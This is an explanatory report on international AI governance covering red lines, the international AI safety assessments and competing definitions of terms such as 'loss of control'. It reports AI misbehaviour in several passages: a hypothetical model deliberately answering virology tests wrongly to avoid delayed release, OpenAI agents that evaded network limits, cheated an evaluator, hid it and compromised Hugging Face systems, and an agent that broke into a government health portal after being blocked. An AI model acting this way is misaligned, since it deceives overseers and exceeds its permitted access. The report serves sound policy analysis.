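Suppose testers ask a model virology questions to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon. The model infers that a high score would delay its release, so it deliberately gives wrong answers. The testers notice and publish the result. Has the model crossed the Beijing line on deception?

The Beijing wording covers the subject of this lie, because the model hid its ability to cross another red line. It would not cover a lie about finishing a programming task. But one episode does not amount to "consistently", and the testers caught the lie, so they did not end up misunderstanding the model. The model therefore did not cross this red line, although the result is a serious warning.

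It is hard to test whether a model has crossed this red line, because any deception that testers report is one that eventually failed, while a model that had crossed the line would look safe. Researchers could get around this by having one team train a model to hide a dangerous ability and a second team try to find it without being told what it is. If the second team failed repeatedly, the model would have crossed the line, even though researchers had made it deceptive, because the line concerns what a system is able to do. The model would not have crossed a line that covered only what models do of their own accord.

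Real testers don't have another team to tell them the answer. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* highlights a warning from the International AI Safety Report that testing is also getting harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being studied.

Nobody yet has the international authority to decide whether a model has crossed a red line. The Oxford signatories wanted developers to satisfy regulators, and the Beijing signatories also put the burden of proof on developers. In practice, the laboratories judge for themselves. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven dangers, including strategic deception. An accompanying technical report checked 18 leading models against these lines and indicators. Another laboratory could set its lines elsewhere and reach a different conclusion about the same model.

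Better science would only partly solve this. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists from different countries can work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require, but that verification will never remove all the politics from decisions such as where to place red lines. For example, an experiment can show that a model fools its testers 30% of the time, but not whether that is often enough to count as "consistently".

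### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Civil society groups took up the idea in a public appeal to governments, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations initially signed the appeal, according to an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By July 2026, more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Several IDAIS participants signed, including Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton,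 also signed. The list of organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities also mentions technical red lines, according to the same article.

The campaign deliberately endorses no specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them, but it does give examples. Some concern how AI is used, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it pass itself off as human. Others concern how AI behaves, such as replicating itself without permission or being impossible to shut down immediately if people lose control of it. Leaving the lines undefined probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means the signatories have agreed only that lines are needed, not where to draw them.

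The organisers then held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas "surfaced independently" each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The workshops were not fully independent, however, since the same campaign convened them all.

It is also much easier to agree on areas than on rules. One of the workshops brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London for the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says that the red lines it lists had notable support but not the participants' full consensus.

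The campaign had also suggested a timetable in which states would endorse the first red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and the UN's Global Dialogue would define more in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. In its own account of its progress, the campaign mentions a workshop during the India summit but no endorsement by governments.

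More political support came in the autumn. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines, independent verification and common safety limits, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This is the closest governments have come to the coalition the campaign had in mind, but the countries would still have to agree on the limits that testing would check.

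Trump, by contrast, used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. A coalition could agree on red lines without the United States, but they would not bind the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable runs almost a year past the campaign's deadline, and such a framework would not have to prohibit anything. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories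 asked for.

### Whether anyone can measure a red line

The campaign points to arms control treaties as evidence that red lines can work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. But inspectors can count and weigh chemical weapons, while no comparable measure exists for a model's ability to deceive people or seek power.

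Researchers who study AI risk take this objection seriously. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real concern, but regulators cannot enforce it consistently without a numerical threshold.

The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for AI systems that do AI research. One observed that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a developer could stay below a numerical limit on a benchmark while the danger grew in a way the benchmark did not capture. Others worried that drawing lines too early would hold back useful work.

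*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) objects that lists of forbidden outputs are always reactive, because people add each item only after something has gone wrong. It proposes looking instead for patterns in a model's reasoning that make dangerous outputs in general more likely. That might catch problems earlier, but a pattern of reasoning is, if anything, harder to measure than an output.

Russell replies that the alternative to red lines is worse. He told a conference in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to define "safe" (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). But people can list some things they definitely do not want a system to do.

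The IDAIS statements propose early-warning thresholds, which let regulators respond to something they can measure before a model reaches the red line. They also propose that developers carry the burden of proof. Poor measurement would then be a reason to delay a release, which gives developers an incentive to improve the tests. The drawback is that cautious rules will hold back some harmless models, which makes the rules harder for governments and companies to accept.

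These answers work better for some lines than for others. Testers can compare how well novices plan a laboratory task with and without a model, or run a model against a copy of a bank's network, and then choose a cautious limit. A good result on a test for deception is also what a deceptive model would try to produce. To set a limit on power-seeking, people would first have to agree on how much influence is "undue" for a system that companies deploy to act on their behalf. This may be partly why the London signatories concentrated on cyberattacks and biology, and asked for thresholds.

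## Shared scientific assessments

In a shared scientific assessment, experts from many countries, often picked with governments' help, review the published research on a subject and write down what it shows, how strong the evidence is and where it conflicts. They run no new experiments. The assessment is meant to help diplomats agree on the facts before they negotiate over what to do. It is also meant to be harder to dismiss than an IDAIS statement, which a sceptical government can treat as the opinion of people who were already worried.

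Assessments also help governments that could not do this work themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good rules, but AI changes so fast that they may miss the chance to act if they wait for firm evidence. An assessment can shorten the wait by showing governments what researchers already know, but it cannot make up for studies that nobody has done.

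### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for this report in November 2023, and Britain commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with support from a secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The first full edition followed an interim version and came out in January 2025, before the summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in India.

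Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. Australia's nominee for the second edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The advisers give technical feedback, through which a government can raise objections, but they do not control the text. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the second edition together had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

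A government "backs" the report by nominating an adviser, which does not commit it to agreeing with the result. Twenty-nine countries did so for the 2026 edition, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine.
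- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.
- **Africa and the Middle East:** Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States was one of the 30 countries that backed the first edition, but it declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the report came out. This probably changed the content very little, because advisers only comment, but it reduced the report's authority somewhat. China still backs the report, but the US government can now treat it as other people's work.

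The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The second edition found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, and that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. It describes current methods of managing risk as "improving but insufficient". "Insufficient" comes close to a recommendation, since it implies that somebody should do more, but the report doesn't specify who should do what.

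At a session of the New Delhi summit, Bengio cited the rapid rise of AI agents as a change since the first edition. These agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)).

The sharpest recorded disagreement is about loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the first edition reported that experts' opinions varied "greatly": some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Reporting this disagreement is more candid than issuing a joint statement that everyone signs. But "some" could mean a handful of people or nearly half the field, and the difference would matter to a minister deciding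 how much to spend on the problem.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* mentions that the Secretary-General had recommended them. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, so the distribution of seats doesn't match that of computing power. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes much of what American and Chinese officials most need to discuss.

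The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it.

This rule makes agreement easier, but it hides useful information about where the members disagree. The report records disagreements between studies, not between members, so a reader cannot tell, for instance, whether the two Chinese members and the two American members interpret the evidence on loss of control in the same way.

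Most of the disputes that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI records are about the economy. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Forecasts differ even more. One estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others put GDP 5–7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel cites a large survey in which experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than about how fast AI would advance. If that is right, governments that wait to see how capable AI becomes will still not know how it will affect jobs.

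The panel also could not draw a confident conclusion about the size of the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons, although studies show that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed to develop them. Three months earlier, the IDAIS declaration in London had called for mandatory DNA screening. Bengio helps to lead both groups, so the difference probably has more to do with the type of document than with the people. An assessment has to report that the danger is unmeasured, but a declaration can still call for precautions against it.

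The report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it is sometimes prescriptive. In the chapter on human rights, the panel writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Elsewhere the panel, itself a UN body, calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few firms, but criticizes it for recommending no reforms to redistribute control.

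### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel published the first of its shorter "thematic briefs", about an incident that began in OpenAI's tests. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

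The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, cites disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It explains how such behaviour can arise from training, in which developers reward an agent for achieving a high score. The agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable agents are better at doing both and at concealing it.

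In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio gives three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. According to the brief, experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, and no reliable estimate of its likelihood exists. But the panel did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. People stopped these agents, which does not show that they could stop more capable ones. This position is sensible, since one contained incident is weak evidence about future systems in either direction. The press release uses stronger language, concluding that "the traditional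 model of safeguarding is unravelling".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the whole approach. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They think the panel treats a company's failure as a technical mystery. For them, holding companies liable for misconduct would be reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

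They also criticise the panel's language. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it then describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group.

The criticism of the language is fair, because a reader who reaches the second passage is likely to forget the disclaimer. The main objection is weaker, because the panel named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release, and a company can be at fault for a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. The panel also discusses liability, but notes that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the choice of a first case matters. By starting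 with a case about runaway agents, the panel made loss of control its most visible subject, although its July report had covered subjects as different as crop forecasts and chatbots for lonely people.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus avoids many of these disputes because its contributors agree on what scientists should study rather than on what is true. Singapore's government hosted a conference in 2025 to identify research that experts broadly consider valuable. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's own account, describes the result as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* builds on the International AI Safety Report, according to its abstract.

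The first edition sorted research into three groups, and the second, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps them:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to find out how dangerous a system is. It includes testing, predicting effects on society, assessing the risk of loss of control, and building secure facilities for evaluation.
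- **Development** covers ways to build a system that deserves trust. Researchers define what the system is for, design it, and then verify that it works as specified.
- **Control** covers ways to monitor a system and intervene once people are using it.

The middle group covers reliability more fully than any other part of the three assessments. An engineer can check that a system works as specified without having a view on catastrophic risk.

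The July 2026 edition came out of a second conference, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI when other protections fail. A companion report covers managing the risks of autonomous agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute links these changes to growing misuse and incidents over the previous year, and to the wider use of agents.

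Agreeing on priorities is easier than agreeing on findings. An expert who thinks loss of control is likely and one who thinks it implausible can both want better tests for it, the first to prepare for the danger and the second to show that it is small. This makes the Singapore approach useful between countries that distrust each other. But a shared list of questions gives negotiators no facts to rely on and obliges nobody to pay for the research.

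### Who has the last word

In September 2024, a UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The panel the UN eventually created differs from the IPCC in one important way. IPCC scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, with the scientists present to defend the evidence, so both groups have to accept the text.

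| Assessment | Who writes it | What governments do | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under a chair | Nominate advisers, who comment | January 2025, then February 2026 |
| UN panel on AI | 40 appointed members | Appoint the members in the General Assembly | Annual reports, with briefs in between |
| Singapore Consensus | Conference participants, some from government institutes | Singapore hosts | One edition a year so far |
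| IPCC | Scientists | Approve the summary line by line | Several years for each full cycle |

Neither the UN nor its members review or approve the UN panel's findings. If the panel's report had needed the same government approval, the American and Chinese delegations would each have had reasons to object to the summary's warning that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Either could have held up the text until that sentence was vague enough to accept.

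But line-by-line approval also has an advantage, because a government that has accepted a sentence in front of all the others will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in a later negotiation. No government has accepted anything in the UN panel's report, and each remains free to ignore it. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) presented the panel's design as a balance between rigour and legitimacy. For now the case for independence seems stronger, because the United States has already refused to back one assessment, and under the IPCC's procedure a reluctant government could delay a text that it can now only ignore.

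The panel does not need government approval, but that does not settle whether it is independent. A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel does publish some information about its funding and staffing. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund. UN officials run its secretariat, and staff of the United Nations University helped with drafting but answered to the panel on content. These rules protect members from instructions but reveal less about how the members chose their topics or settled their disagreements.

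The AI assessments also have to come out much faster than the IPCC's. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A report that took several years would describe systems no longer in use. The UN panel published its brief within about two months of the incident's end, as an "advance unedited version" that it plans to update.

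Haste led to a small error in the preliminary report. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, compares 2018 with 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. The error matters little by itself, but politicians tend to quote executive summaries. A line-by-line review might well have caught it. The panel's finding that AI agents' tasks are doubling in length every few months also calls for some caution, since it comes from one study of certain software tasks.

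### Whether the assessments duplicate each other

Three international assessments seem like a lot for such a young field, especially for a small country with one official to read them. Bengio leads two of them, and the third built on one of his. They also repeat some points. For example, both the UN panel and the Safety Report warn that models can recognise when someone is testing them. These warnings are not independent confirmations, because both draw on much of the same research.

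The UN panel argues that it is needed because other assessments are limited in geography, subject or continuity, whereas it is a standing body. In its July 2026 press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its work the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because the Safety Report had already appeared twice, with advisers from every inhabited continent, although that report concentrates on risks.

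The better argument is that the UN panel covers subjects the Safety Report was not set up to examine in depth, and represents countries it leaves out. Its members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They report, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A report that focused on the most advanced models in English could easily miss such errors, which are a more immediate safety problem for a clinic in the region than a rogue AI agent.

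Having several assessments also protects against the loss of one. The United States withdrew its support from the Safety Report, but two American scientists still sit on the UN panel. If the panel lost its funding or political support, the Safety Report could continue. Having three assessments would be more wasteful if they began to issue conflicting findings in the same week, each with its own vocabulary, and left governments to choose the one they liked.

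### What governments have done with them

All three assessments have reached officials. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, discussed the Safety Report with Bengio on stage. The UN panel's preliminary report was the scientific starting point for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Two days after the panel published its brief, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sorts its research priorities by policy area so officials can find the ones that concern them.

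It is much harder to find a case where a government gave any of these documents as its reason for a decision. The leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI at about the same time as the UN brief came out. But governments usually need more than a few days to negotiate a joint text, so the incident itself is a likelier influence than the panel's account of it. The clearest documented use of an assessment is by other scientists, the Singapore participants, who built on the Safety Report.

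The UN panel's influence on governments is hard to trace, partly because of the rule against recommendations. The panel observed that no single country or company sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and described how aviation and other industries handle the problem. If it had asked governments to set up a shared system for reporting incidents by a certain date, anyone could check which of them had done so. A government that set one up now might be acting on the panel's evidence, but it wouldn't need to say so. The panel's next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

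## Shared terminology

Governments that set up a shared system for reporting AI incidents, like those the UN panel described in aviation and other industries, would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Officials in different countries would then have to apply that definition in the same way. If a treaty prohibited the release of "unsafe" models but let each country decide what "unsafe" meant, every government could comply by its own definition and still release models that others thought were banned.

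### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English-language debates about AI, safety usually means preventing harm that a system causes, while security usually means protecting the system, or a country, from people who intend harm. Chinese speakers can make the distinction with extra words, but they often leave it to context.

In the sentence "Countries should work together to maintain AI *anquan*," the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. If it means safety, a government that agrees might test models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and warn other countries about failures. If it means security, the same government might guard its models against theft, keep foreign software out of its power grid and tell outsiders as little as possible about any weaknesses. An American who signed the sentence expecting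 test results might get none, even if China kept its word.

In November 2026, Xi urged both countries to guard against "safety risks". The usual Chinese phrase for this is *anquan fengxian*, which a translator could just as well translate as "security risks". German, Spanish and Russian, like Chinese, have one common word for both safety and security.

"Secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) is harder still, because it has a history in trade disputes. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to move most of their technology to "secure and controllable" products by 2019. Foreign companies saw this as a way to favour Chinese suppliers, and the regulator suspended the rule in 2015 after the companies and their governments objected. Xi used the same phrase about AI at a conference in July 2026. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied US-China talks on AI for the research organisation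 GovAI, warns that words such as "security", "controllability" and "reliability" can refer either to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats.

A hospital might call a diagnostic model reliable because it gives correct answers, while a ministry might call it reliable because no foreign government can order the supplier to switch it off. Both are reasonable aims, but testing the model's accuracy doesn't show whether a foreign government could have it switched off. American officials also mix the two aims. The State Department's Pax Silica programme, an economic security initiative, is meant to strengthen the AI supply chain.

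### Glossaries and technical standards

The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue has tried to address such problems by compiling a glossary of AI terms. Because private citizens wrote it, the glossary binds neither government, but negotiators can use it to spot words that are likely to cause misunderstandings. The most useful entries are probably those that record two meanings instead of making the sides choose one.

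The dialogue has since moved on to a more difficult term, "loss of control". More than 30 people took part in its thirteenth round, in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025. According to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an account by Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), they worked through specific scenarios to improve "mutual understanding of concepts and terminology related to 'loss of control.'" The main subject was a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. They also held an exercise on "inconsistencies in AI system behavior", which is a reliability problem.

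The account does not give an agreed definition of loss of control. Six months later, Tsinghua CISS returned to the problem in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode with two Chinese academics and an Alibaba researcher that included a segment on why shared terminology matters.

Working from scenarios seems like a good method because people can use the same definition and still disagree about how it applies to an actual event. It is better to discover such disagreements before an emergency.

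Engineers have gone further than diplomats in defining shared terms. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard published in 2022, defines basic AI terms for use in other standards. It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and calls a system controllable if a human or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. Neither definition refers to where the system comes from, so a government would struggle to use a text that adopted them as a reason to exclude foreign suppliers.

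American and Chinese experts both belong to the committee that wrote the standard, so the terms are not foreign to either country. But the standard is voluntary, and its 2022 edition does not define "loss of control."

### Competing definitions of loss of control

Several official and scientific texts define loss of control, or at least give criteria for when it has occurred. The Hugging Face incident, in which people eventually stopped OpenAI's agents, is a good case for comparing the texts.

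| Text | What counts | Does the Hugging Face incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first edition (2025) | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | No, because people regained control |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Arguably yes, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
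| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025) | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | AI acquires outside resources by itself, replicates itself, seeks power or tries to seize control from humans | Partly, because the agents gained access to outside systems but did not try to take control from humans |

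Some of these answers are debatable. The EU code describes a kind of risk, not a kind of event, so applying it to an incident takes some interpretation. The Californian law doesn't define loss of control. It only lists the kinds of incident that developers must report, including a separate category for models that deceive their developers. The Chinese framework describes a future danger. But the main disagreement is real, because the Safety Report reserves the term for cases where control may be permanently lost, while the EU code also covers cases where people can still shut the system down but can't get it to do as they ask.

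An earlier incident involving an OpenAI agent is even harder to classify. In June 2026 the agent was gathering Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. It found its own way into a government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Nobody knew about this until OpenAI noticed it in August, so nobody had tried and failed to stop the agent. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September. None of the four texts clearly answers whether people can lose control of something they are not watching. CCTV discusses both incidents under the heading *yuejie* (越界), or "crossing the line", which leaves that question open.

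The differences partly reflect what each text is for. Scientists who want to describe a catastrophe will choose a narrow definition. A legislator needs something a court can establish, such as an injury, and a regulator who wants early warning needs a broad definition. The differences become a problem when two governments have to act on the same term. Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other about any "loss of control", but one used the Safety Report's definition and the other used the EU's broader one. The government using the Safety Report's definition would not report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and the other might conclude that it was hiding something.

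A scale could solve much of this. The lowest level might cover agents that break their operators' rules but stop when told to, the next might cover agents that operators temporarily cannot stop, and the highest might cover agents that nobody can stop. Governments could then agree on which levels they have to report, even if they disagree about which level to call "loss of control". The risk tiers the experts discussed in Dubai might be a step towards such a scale.

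### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The clearest success in agreeing on shared terms is the definition of an AI system. To set the scope of its 2019 principles, the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, defined it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By early 2021 the US Congress had put almost the same words into law.

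The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, covered software built with any technique on an attached list. This included statistical methods that ordinary office software had used for decades, and critics also expected the list to go out of date quickly.

Chatbots and image generators then made the OECD's wording look dated as well, because text and pictures do not fit easily under "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the OECD's members agreed on a revised definition, and the EU adopted most of it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, used the revised definition in its convention on AI, and the convention's explanatory report names the OECD as the source.

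| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Systems have "varying levels of autonomy" |
| US law, 2021 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Adds "content" | A separate sentence notes that systems vary in both |
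| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Autonomy is part of the definition, and a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |

The revision also added that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output, which helps separate AI from ordinary software that follows rules a programmer wrote. It dropped "human-defined" because training data can give a system objectives that nobody chose. ISO/IEC 22989 still has that phrase, so engineers and lawyers do not use quite the same definition.

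The remaining differences between the three newer texts are small but could matter in court. The OECD and the Council of Europe only note that systems vary in autonomy, whereas the EU requires some autonomy for a system to count as AI. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, this means some independence from human involvement. A tool that needs a person to operate every step might therefore fall under the convention but not under the EU's law.

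The OECD and European definitions probably influenced each other, since many of the same governments were involved in all three texts. The European Parliament used "explicit or implicit objectives" in its version of the law in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted the phrase.

This success is only modest evidence that the United States and China could agree on a definition of "loss of control". China belongs to neither organisation. The OECD could revise its definition quickly because it is not binding. Defining an AI system only determines what a rule applies to, while a definition of loss of control could determine whether a particular company or government had failed. American law still uses the 2019 wording, so adoption is incomplete even among allies.

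### "Super Intelligence" and "AI", September 2026

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced the same agreement but used different names for its subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The rest of the wording is so similar that the two sides probably drafted it together, though the next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

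The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China has not confirmed this, although both governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel. When reporters asked about the term, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language list of the summit's outcomes uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

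The difference matters less than it seems. Four days after the visit, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines the new term as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence. That law contains the OECD's wording from 2019, which diplomats negotiated in Paris and which covers spam filters. So when the White House writes about "SI incidents", it is officially using the OECD's definition.

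The word already had another meaning. AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that is smarter than people. In the same week that Giella described the confusion, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If Congress used the order's definition, the ban would cover much of the software on an ordinary phone. A Chinese official who knew only the companies' meaning could instead assume that the incident channel was only for emergencies with machines smarter than any human, which would exclude every incident so far.

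American usage is not settled either. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The State Department's page on Pax Silica introduces the programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times, by Giella's count. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the new term for models close to superintelligence in the companies' sense, which would give the term two official meanings in the US.

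### The renamed institutes

Governments had already begun to drop the word "safety". Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

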